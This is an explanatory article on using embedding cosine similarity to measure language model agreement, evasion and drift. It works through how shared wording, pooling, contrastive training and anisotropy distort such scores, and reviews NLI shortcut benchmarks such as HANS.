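# Embedding similarity as a measure of language model behavior, and the problem of shared words

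## What is an embedding-similarity score, and how can shared words distort it?

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a short formula turns the two lists into a single score. Search engines use these scores to match a query with documents that phrase the same thing differently. Researchers and developers have also used them to study the behavior of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take the score as a sign that a model agreed with its user, evaded a question, or changed its behavior from one month to the next.

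The score takes little compute and requires no human reader, but it also rises when two texts share words, regardless of what the texts mean. A reply that contradicts a user while repeating the user's phrases can score higher than a reply that agrees in different words.

### From two texts to one number

An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) that a model produces to represent a text. A sentence encoder is a model trained to turn a whole sentence or passage into one embedding. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current encoder from Google. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. A 24-layer neural network then adjusts each token's vector based on all the others, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The encoder averages the token vectors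 into one, converts that average to 768 numbers however long the text is, and rescales the resulting vector to length 1.

The individual numbers rarely mean much by themselves. What counts is where the whole vector lies relative to other vectors, because training pushes texts with similar meanings close together. The usual gauge of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings A and B:

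cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction, so doubling every number in A does not change the result. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity.

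Lexical overlap, the degree to which two texts use the same words, is simpler to measure than embedding similarity. One measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Texts with the same vocabulary score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Synonyms count as different words, and "not" counts no more than "the".

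### What people want the score to show

A construct is the property that a measure is meant to capture. Researchers use the angle between two vectors to stand in for a construct such as agreement, evasion or drift. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to how easily researchers rename a convenient geometric quantity, most often cosine similarity, as a social concept without checking that it tracks the concept. They point out that a high distance may reflect a real conceptual break or only a change of vocabulary.

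Agreement is a matter of stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes a claim. A response agrees with a user when it supports the user's claim. Much of the interest in agreement comes from work on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. *SyPS* (2026) labels a response sycophantic when it endorses the user's belief or framing uncritically, without an independent or balanced assessment. Agreement is broader than sycophancy, because a model can agree with a user who is right.

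Evasion means responding to a question without giving what was asked for. *EvasionBench* (2026), a collection of questions and answers from company earnings calls, grades answers as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. In one intermediate case, someone asks how a manager is thinking about the balance sheet and about opportunities for joint ventures and acquisitions. The manager praises the balance sheet and says the company continues to evaluate opportunities. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a contest on detecting political evasion, uses a finer scheme of nine labels. These distinguish a speaker who drops the topic altogether from one who acknowledges it and then moves to a tangent, and only the second is likely to keep using the questioner's words.

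Drift is a change in a model's behavior, whether over time, during a conversation, between model versions or between wordings of a prompt. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, study drift between wordings by rephrasing a prompt without changing its intent and examining how much the responses change.

These constructs call for two different comparisons. One is between the prompt and the response. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) had students discuss policy questions while a language model proposed compromises, then computed the cosine between each participant's opinion and the model's proposal. They interpret a cosine of 1 as "complete agreement" and −1 as completely opposite positions, but list as a limitation that cosine may miss qualitative aspects of agreement. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares a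 question with the text a model writes before its answer, but treats the score only as a measure of relevance, because a paraphrase of the question can score high without containing any step of reasoning.

The other comparison is between a response and an earlier response. *SAHOO* (2026) computes the cosine distance between a system's baseline response and a later one, then halves it to give a score from 0 to 1. It interprets a score of 0 as semantic identity. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) tracks the distance between consecutive outputs as two models answer each other for 25 turns, to detect when the conversation collapses into repetition.

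A response shares words with its prompt when the model echoes the user, which may be to agree, to object or to restate the question before dodging it. Two responses to the same prompt both draw on its vocabulary, so they tend to resemble each other whatever positions they take. A comparison over time also needs a baseline, because a model's responses vary even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large shifts in performance on several tasks between the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but also that a single version, asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

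Neither comparison has a natural cut-off. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles found an average cosine of 0.64 between students' opinions and the proposals those students finally accepted. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) compared the written reasoning of AI agents that were sorting texts into categories. Pairs of agents that agreed on the category averaged 0.957, and pairs that disagreed averaged 0.904. The score correlated with agreement in that study (0.54), but even the pairs that disagreed scored well above the students' 0.64. The texts and settings differed, so the values need not match, which is a good reason not to read the cosine as a percentage of agreement.

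### A worked example

The effect of shared words is easiest to see with word counts instead of a neural encoder. Each distinct word gets its own position in the vector, and the value there is the number of times the text uses that word. The cosine formula works the same way on these vectors as on embeddings. Researchers use a similar measure specifically to compare wording. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares model replies with the preceding human turn using both word counts that give rare words more weight and sentence embeddings. The numbers below come from plain counts, and a neural encoder would give different ones.

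Suppose a user writes "remote work makes teams more productive", and consider four possible replies.

| Reply | Stance | Jaccard overlap with prompt | Word-count cosine with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "remote work makes teams less productive" | disagrees | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 2. "remote work makes teams very productive" | agrees | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 3. "I agree people get more done at home" | agrees | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1/√48 = 0.14 |
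| 4. "I disagree people get more done in offices" | disagrees | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1/√48 = 0.14 |

Reply 1 keeps five of the prompt's six words and replaces "more" with "less". The two texts contain seven distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 5/7. The five shared words give a dot product of 5. Each vector has six entries of 1, so its length is √6, and the cosine is 5 / (√6 × √6), or 5/6. Reply 3 has eight words and shares only "more" with the prompt. These two texts contain thirteen distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/13. The dot product is 1, and the cosine is 1 / (√6 × √8), or 1/√48.

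Changing "less" to "very" in reply 1 reverses its stance but doesn't change any of the numbers. Replies 3 and 4 also have opposite stances and the same numbers. When word overlap is equal, this score can't be used to tell stances apart.

If we compare only replies 1 and 3, the score looks worse than uninformative, because the reply that disagrees gets 0.83 and the one that agrees gets 0.14. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly inverted ranking gives 0. With agreement as the positive case, replies 1 and 3 give an AUROC of 0. Replies 2 and 4 give an AUROC of 1, because there the agreeing reply is the one that repeats the prompt. All four together give 0.5, if a tie counts as half. The formula and the prompt are the same in all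 three comparisons, so the AUROC changes only because of which replies the tester collected.

Replies 1 and 3 were chosen to show the problem, but people produce such pairs without trying, because reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this in his own test texts. Reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original and full faithful rewrites about 0.06, close to the 0.71 and 0.08 in the table. His controlled tests show that this imbalance can make neural encoders look inverted too, with reversals scoring higher than faithful rewrites.

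Suppose a model gives reply 2 before an update and reply 1 after it. The model has reversed its position, but the word-count cosine distance between the two answers is only 0.17. If it instead moves from reply 2 to reply 3, it still agrees with the user, but the distance is 1 because the two replies share no words. If a drift alarm ran on word counts with a cut-off of 0.4, the value used in a deployed system that Frias audited, it would miss the reversal and flag the harmless rewording.

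*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures drift by the Jaccard overlap between repeated outputs. It describes lexical measurement as a conservative lower bound on behavioral drift, though it acknowledges that harmless paraphrase can inflate such a measure. Lexical measurement cannot be a lower bound in general, because it registers the largest possible change in wording between reply 2 and reply 3, even though the stance is the same.

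### Overlap as a confound

Lexical overlap acts here as a confound, which is something other than the property of interest that affects the score and varies with that property. Across all four replies, overlap affects the score but is unrelated to stance, so it only adds noise that obscures differences in stance. Between replies 1 and 3, overlap also increases with disagreement, so the score ranks them in the wrong order.

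Li and colleagues, in setting out the Proxy Presumption, give a formula for how this can happen inside an embedding. Imagine that each embedding splits cleanly into a part c that carries the construct and a part z that carries everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine between texts 1 and 2 is then

(c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

If z is much longer than c, the cosine depends mostly on z. Suppose c stands for stance and has length 1, while z stands for wording and has length 3. Two texts with opposite stances and identical wording score (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8. Two texts with the same stance and unrelated wording score (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1. The contradictory pair scores higher even though the encoder in this example represents stance perfectly. Real embeddings may not separate this cleanly, and Li and colleagues argue that one cannot recover the construct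 from them without further assumptions or controls.

Some researchers design their studies to guard against this problem. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares what an agent says publicly in a debate with what it says off the record. The study removes the decision label from the front of each response before embedding it, so that the label's words do not affect the score, and compares the labels separately. Maiti and colleagues trust the score more, describing cosine distance between embeddings as reflecting content "independent of their exact lexical form". Their experiment could not really test this claim, because when a conversation collapses into a loop, the words and the meaning repeat together, and a measure that only counts words would also detect the loop.

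### What a neural encoder might change

Word counts are a crude stand-in for a neural embedding because they don't capture that working at home is remote work, or that "less" is the opposite of "more". A neural encoder can learn both in training, and would probably score reply 3 well above 0.14. But it still builds the embedding from individual tokens, and recent tests suggest that wording still has some influence on the score.

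In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models triplets of texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the original's words with a different meaning. A model passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Dedicated embedding models, including the large Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passed almost every time when the distractor mostly swapped one named entity for another. They struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Changing "more productive" to "less productive" seems closer to the hard cases, since the entities stay the same.

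Measurements of physical quantities make a cleaner test because the right answer is objective. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 embedding models give higher similarity scores to lengths, weights, volumes and times that are closer to each other. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" scored as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The best model ordered about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The similarity scores followed how the measurements were written more than the quantities themselves.

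So neural encoders do better than word counts, but wording still distorts their scores. How much of that distortion remains when the texts are a user's prompt and a model's reply?

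## Why do sentence encoders respond to shared words?

An encoder first looks up a starting vector for each token, so two texts that share a word start with the same vector for it. Training could in principle teach the encoder to ignore wording that doesn't affect meaning, but the usual training methods only partly reward this.

### From tokens to one vector

Pooling is the step that turns many token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them. If a text X has n tokens, with vectors x₁ to xₙ, its embedding is

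μ_X = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Last-token pooling keeps only the vector at the final position, which often holds a special end marker. It is common in models that process text from left to right, because only the last position's vector can depend on the whole text.

Mean pooling ties the score to individual tokens. For a second text Y with m tokens, the dot product of the two averages works out to

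μ_X · μ_Y = (1 / nm) × (the sum of xᵢ · yⱼ over all pairs of tokens)

The numerator of the cosine is the average dot product over every pairing of a token from X with a token from Y. A word that appears in both texts adds a large dot product to that average, unless the encoder's layers have moved its two vectors apart.

If the layers did nothing, and the vectors of different words all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, mean pooling would give exactly the word-count cosine. For "remote work makes teams more productive" and the same sentence with "less" in place of "more", that cosine is 5/6. Replacing one word in a text of n distinct words would leave a cosine of (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.98 for 46 words, so a one-word reversal lowers the similarity less as replies get longer. Any improvement a neural encoder makes on this baseline comes from its layers.

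Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, tested how much the layers help with small edits. They took 500 excerpts, averaging 46 words, from two books and made two versions of each, replacing one, two or three words with synonyms in one version and random words in the other. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random-word version. With mean pooling, the two versions scored almost the same against the original, and the correlation between their scores across excerpts was 0.94. Last-token pooling also barely separated the two sets of scores, although their correlation was 0.50 after one replacement and 0.92 after two. The results probably exaggerate the problem for trained sentence encoders, because the experiment used GPT-style language-model embeddings and "right" is a poor synonym for "good"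 in that sentence.

In a more controlled study, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) chose 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses, such as "bank". They measured how much a model's internal activations (the values its neurons compute) overlapped for the same word in two senses, and for two different words with the same sense. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning.

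They express the gap as a fraction of the full range:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

A positive R means that word form contributes more overlap than meaning does. R stays above zero at every layer of every model Ait Hou and Hwa tested, though in GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. In the starting vectors, before any layer, R is between 0.71 and 0.88 depending on the model. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect does not come only from those vectors. But their criterion for this was that R should be higher inside the layers than at the start, and in GPT-2 it is mostly lower. A simpler explanation is that the starting vector contains the word's identity and the layers only partly remove it.

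The study measured single words in general language models, not whole-sentence embeddings, but it does show that the vectors that go into the average carry word form as well as meaning. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, found something similar with idioms, where the words are a poor guide to the meaning. A good model should place "eager beaver" nearer to "hardworking person" than to "impatient rodent". Cosine similarity correlated moderately to strongly with word overlap, both in older models with one fixed vector per word and in models that use context. The researchers concluded that the models relied on superficial lexical clues.

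### What training rewards

Developers train a language model to predict missing or upcoming words. That task doesn't compare the vectors of two whole texts, so there is no particular reason for the cosine between them to match human judgments of similarity.

Cosines from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, depend more on wording than human similarity ratings do. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It compared the ratings and BERT's cosines with edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.25 with the human ratings and −0.50 with BERT's cosines. Some correlation is correct, because sentences that differ by a few edits often do mean similar things, but BERT's was twice as strong as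 the human ratings justify. One of the paper's examples is "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych had already proposed a remedy in *Sentence-BERT* (2019). The most accurate systems of the time processed both sentences together, so comparing every pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs. Sentence-BERT needs only 10,000 because it runs the same network on each sentence separately, then pools the token vectors and compares the results by cosine. Training on labeled sentence pairs makes the cosine informative, and it raised the correlation with human ratings on the same benchmark from 0.46 to 0.77. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) reports an even larger gain from the same kind of training for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from 0.34 to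 0.81.

Most current encoders use contrastive training. As *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) describes it, this pulls associated texts together and pushes other texts apart. The associated texts are typically paraphrases, a statement and something it implies, or a search query and a relevant document. A common version minimizes this loss for each text a, its partner p and a batch of other texts n:

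loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / (e^(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(a, n)/τ)) ]

The constant τ sets how heavily the loss weights the texts other than p that are closest to a. The loss is small whenever p is clearly closer to a than the other texts are, whatever the reason.

Suppose τ is 0.05, the partner has a cosine of 0.6, and 1,000 unrelated texts each have a cosine of 0.1. The loss is then about 0.04, compared with 6.9 if all the texts were equally close. An encoder could reach this low loss by matching topics and names alone, and learning finer distinctions would then reduce it very little. Adding one text that contradicts a in nearly the same words, with a cosine of 0.55, raises the loss to about 0.35, and training can then reduce it substantially by separating that text from a. Researchers call such a text a hard negative. A random batch will rarely contain one, so developers have to supply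 it.

The partners can also teach the wrong lesson. *StaRSE* (2026) trains a compact Russian encoder on pairs of adjacent sentences from the same document, after discarding pairs with too few words in common. It reduces words to their dictionary forms, ignores common function words, and keeps a pair only if

2 × (number of shared words) / (words in the first + words in the second) ≥ 0.20

If "The minister defended the bridge plan" is followed by "Her deputy called the bridge plan a waste", the sentences share two content words out of four and five, which gives an overlap score of 4/9, or 0.44. The pair passes the filter, so training pulls their embeddings together even though the sentences express opposing views. This makes sense for StaRSE, which uses the filter to remove accidental pairings and acknowledges that neighboring sentences need not be paraphrases. But it would be bad training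 for an encoder that is supposed to detect agreement.

Better training pairs help. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions. Hard negatives made the encoders better at telling concepts apart and more robust in stress tests, but did not improve how they ranked search results, so a developer who picks an encoder by its search performance could miss the difference. Mohr and colleagues also found that this kind of training recalibrates the existing geometry instead of expanding it, which suggests that much of what the language model learned about wording stays in place.

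*Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) tested encoders on matching an instruction to the right label in an app or on a website. For three popular encoders, a few simple features, mainly word overlap and the number of candidate labels, predicted which cases the encoder would get right. Fine-tuning a smaller encoder on the task improved its accuracy but left its successes just as predictable. Part of this reflects the task, since the right label often does repeat a word from the instruction. The study also found that encoders matched human similarity ratings far better than Jaccard overlap did, so they do more than count shared words.

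### When wording outweighs stance

The earlier example, with a stance part c of length 1 and a wording part z of length 3, can also show how much shared wording it takes to mislead the score. Its cosine is

(c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (1² + 3²)

The stance term is 1 for texts on the same side and −1 for texts on opposite sides. The wording term can reach 9.

| Wording | Same stance | Opposite stances |
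|---|---|---|
| identical (z₁ · z₂ = 9) | (1 + 9)/10 = 1.0 | (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8 |
| partly shared (z₁ · z₂ = 3) | (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4 | (−1 + 3)/10 = 0.2 |
| unrelated (z₁ · z₂ = 0) | (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1 | (−1 + 0)/10 = −0.1 |

The score ranks stance correctly within each row, so this encoder would pass a test that held wording constant, but it often ranks stance incorrectly between rows. For example, a contradiction in identical words scores 0.8, twice as much as an agreement in partly shared words. Reversing the stance changes the score by only 0.2, so a disagreeing reply scores higher than an agreeing one if its wording term is more than 2 higher.

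The lengths 1 and 3 are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on their ratio. If stance and wording had equal length, the wording term could range only from −1 to 1, and even the most extreme difference would only produce a tie. Contrastive training gives stance more weight only if stance helps distinguish partners from other texts in the training pairs.

Deleting z while keeping c is hard, as Li and colleagues explain in their work on the Proxy Presumption. They consider a simplified model in which texts arise from independent, normally distributed factors. Rotating the space of those factors leaves the predicted texts unchanged, so training on unlabeled text can't determine which direction is stance. Each number in the embedding may mix stance with topic and style. This mixing doesn't distort the score, because rotation preserves the cosine between two embeddings, but it prevents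 a user from finding and removing the unwanted part without labels or specially constructed pairs.

### Testing encoders with triplets

The triplets that Rizwan and colleagues built put real encoders in the position of the table, by setting wording against meaning. One anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". Its paraphrase is "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes", and its distractor is the anchor with "closed" in place of "open". For an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a distractor x, the encoder succeeds if

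dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, x), dist(p, x))

The success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. Distance here is the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. Its square equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so ranking by distance gives the same result as ranking by cosine similarity. An encoder that ordered the three distances at random would succeed a third of the time.

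The triplets come from two datasets. CounterFact contains unfinished factual statements, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from". The paraphrase keeps the name and changes "was originally from" to "was native to", while the distractor changes the name to Andrew Durante and keeps nearly the original wording. SugarCrepe++ contains image captions, and its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes. Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 CounterFact comparisons and used all 4,752 SugarCrepe++ samples. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests), along with two dedicated embedding models.

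The embedding models' near-perfect results with swapped names came from CounterFact, where the anchor and the paraphrase share a name that the distractor lacks. An encoder that gives names a lot of weight can pass by matching words, which makes these results less impressive. SugarCrepe++ removes this shortcut. The embedding models struggled with its attribute and relation changes, though they did better when the caption's main object changed.

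Rizwan and colleagues suggest that encoders learn from contrastive training to use the easiest signal that separates the training texts, often a difference in entities. Their explanation fits the loss calculation above, but they didn't test it by training encoders on different pairs.

They also ran the test at every layer, since any layer can supply an embedding. For the general language models, averaging the token embeddings usually worked better than taking the last token's, especially on CounterFact. With averaging, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering and leveling off. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but raised success rates in the second half. Even the top layers often failed on SugarCrepe++.

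Rizwan and colleagues tested whether early layers hold the words and later layers gradually replace them with meaning. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to recover the original token from its vector. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, became somewhat easier again later, and got harder near the end. Shared words also caused the most errors in the middle layers, and performance on several standard tests of meaning dipped there.

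So making the words harder to recover from a vector does not necessarily make the vector better at representing meaning. The classifier shows only what a linear method can recover, and distances between vectors may still depend on traces of wording that it misses. The practical result for choosing an encoder is that the best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the last one.

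### High scores without shared words

Texts with few words in common can still have a high cosine, although we would expect a low one if shared words raise the cosine. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) introduced RECOM, a set of Reddit questions from September 2025. They had four language models answer 11,515 of them and compared each answer with a summary of what Reddit users had written. The average cosine was between 99.10% and 99.51%, depending on the model. BLEU-1, roughly the share of an answer's words that also appear in the reference, was between 0.57% and 7.58%.

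They interpret this as evidence that the models preserve meaning while paraphrasing extensively, but their own examples make that hard to believe. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, yet the cosine was 99.52%. Another model answered a question about words people use at work with just a list of words. The reference only describes the kinds of replies people gave, and that pair scored 97.95%. A separate model that checks whether one text implies or contradicts another found neither relation in 86–90% of pairs.

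The choice of encoder is a better explanation. RECOM's cosine uses mean-pooled vectors from RoBERTa-large, a general language model without the extra training that makes a sentence encoder. The embeddings of such models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even the vectors of unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *Contrastive Learning with Prompt-derived Virtual Semantic Prototypes for Unsupervised Sentence Embedding* (2022) found that RoBERTa-large gave all sentence pairs high similarity scores and that contrastive training reduced the problem.

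A simple example shows how crowding produces such scores. Suppose every embedding contains the same vector of length 10, plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the text. Two texts whose own parts are unrelated have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. If their own parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is still 99/101, or 0.98. In terms of c and z, the common vector is a nuisance part that all texts share, whatever their words.

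Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the crowding to between one and five "rogue" dimensions with unusually large values. They computed cosines between random pairs of tokens in the final layer of a smaller RoBERTa, with and without the three most influential of its 768 dimensions. The cosines without those three explained only 30% of the variation in the original cosines. In a model like that, a few dimensions determine both how high the scores are and much of how they differ.

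The starting level varies enormously between encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of sentences:

| Model | Type | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | general language model | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | general language model | 0.954 |
| E5-large | trained sentence encoder | 0.696 |
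| all-MiniLM-L6 | trained sentence encoder | 0.018 |

A cosine of 0.7 is therefore ordinary for unrelated sentences in E5-large, but far above the starting level in all-MiniLM-L6. A high starting level doesn't necessarily ruin the ranking, because raising every pair's cosine by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Ranking suffers when a few directions also hold most of the variation between texts. Parupudi found that cosine's average correlation with the correct labels was 0.32 for encoders with that problem and 0.60 for the rest. E5-large doesn't have the problem, despite its high starting level. Training usually determines whether an encoder has it, but E5-Mistral does despite contrastive training, so it is safer to measure how the variation is distributed than to infer it from the training method.

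RECOM's 99% is therefore weak evidence that the answers preserved meaning. Scoring each answer against the reference for a different question would show how much of the figure comes from crowding alone. BLEU-1 also understates the overlap because it penalizes answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score that balances the two texts, was between 9% and 20%. BERTScore, which matches texts token by token and also has lexical weaknesses, was 83–85%.

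The small differences that remain may still track shared words. Krishnappa and colleagues print four example answers with their scores. Their BLEU-1 scores are 0%, 0.27%, 0.92% and 22.43%, and their cosines rise in the same order: 97.95%, 99.52%, 99.53% and 99.70%. Four hand-picked answers from four different models are weak evidence, but they are consistent with crowding setting the general level of the cosine and shared words raising it slightly.

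## What did inference and paraphrase benchmarks reveal about word-overlap shortcuts?

Researchers have documented the effect of shared words most thoroughly in two older tasks, natural language inference (NLI) and paraphrase detection. In NLI, a model decides whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral toward it. In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. By 2019, models did well on the standard benchmarks for both tasks, but the same models failed badly on test sets that researchers then built so that word overlap pointed to the wrong answer.

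Most of these models did not compare embeddings. BERT, for example, was used as a cross-encoder, which takes both texts together as input and outputs one label or score. A cross-encoder can compare two sentences word by word, while a cosine compares only the embeddings already computed for each sentence. So compressing each text into a single vector can't explain these failures.

### How a shortcut can earn a high score

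Training rewards any rule that fits the examples, and more than one rule may fit. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a deliberately ambiguous arithmetic task. Each training example has the inputs y − 2 and y + 2 and the answer y, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both always work. They fine-tuned a Llama model on these examples, then tested it on inputs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%. A test set built like the training set could not have shown this split, because both rules would have given the same correct answer.

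One shortcut in NLI is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this works in MNLI, a standard collection with about 393,000 training pairs written by crowd workers. They found 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut, based on negation, and keep the overlap rule.

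Researchers can check a benchmark for this problem by scoring the shortcut itself. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, includes a baseline that uses only Jaccard overlap. It labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailments, those in the middle as contradictions and those with the least as neutral. It makes sense that contradictions overlap more than neutral pairs, because an easy way to contradict a sentence is to edit it. The baseline's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54%, while random guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%. On a version of the benchmark filtered to even out the overlap, the score fell to 40%.

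### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models had adopted such rules. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and in every example the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half of the templates produce entailments. The table shows the three heuristics HANS targets, a case where each one fails, and how often BERT was right after training on MNLI.

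| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it fails | BERT on entailments | BERT on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
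| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT, the best of the four models tested, had scored 84% on MNLI. HANS has two labels, so guessing would get 50%, but none of the models got more than 16% on any group of non-entailments. BERT got every case wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

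The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the roughly half who missed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap heuristics are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

The training data seems to be the main cause of the overlap shortcut. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, BERT got essentially everything on HANS right. With the same added data, a model that ignored word order still got only 26% of the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group right. But BERT had learned less than its score suggests. In one experiment, the added data included passives that were not entailments, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with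 "The senators helped the managers", but no passives that were. BERT then rejected every passive in the test that was a true entailment, so it had apparently replaced the overlap shortcut with one about passives.

### How newer models do

These results no longer apply to the strongest models, but they still apply to BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model trained in the ordinary way on MNLI scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap, with large differences between training runs.

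Large language models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without being given any examples. BERT scored 52% on HANS because it labeled about 95% of the pairs as entailments. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%, because the diagrams exaggerated small differences and made the model reject entailments more often. A better HANS score can therefore come from answering "entailment" less often in general, so accuracy on both labels is worth checking.

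GPT-4o dates from 2024, and comparable scores for later models are scarce because developers have mostly stopped reporting NLI results. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that, apart from the GPT-3 paper, no paper announcing a large language model used an NLI benchmark.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a related test on eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from the sentence pairs and calculated how much of each model's performance above chance survived:

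R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

With nouns removed, models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested new pairs based on text from after September 1, 2026. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the text intact, the models got 93–98% of the pairs written to avoid those cues right.

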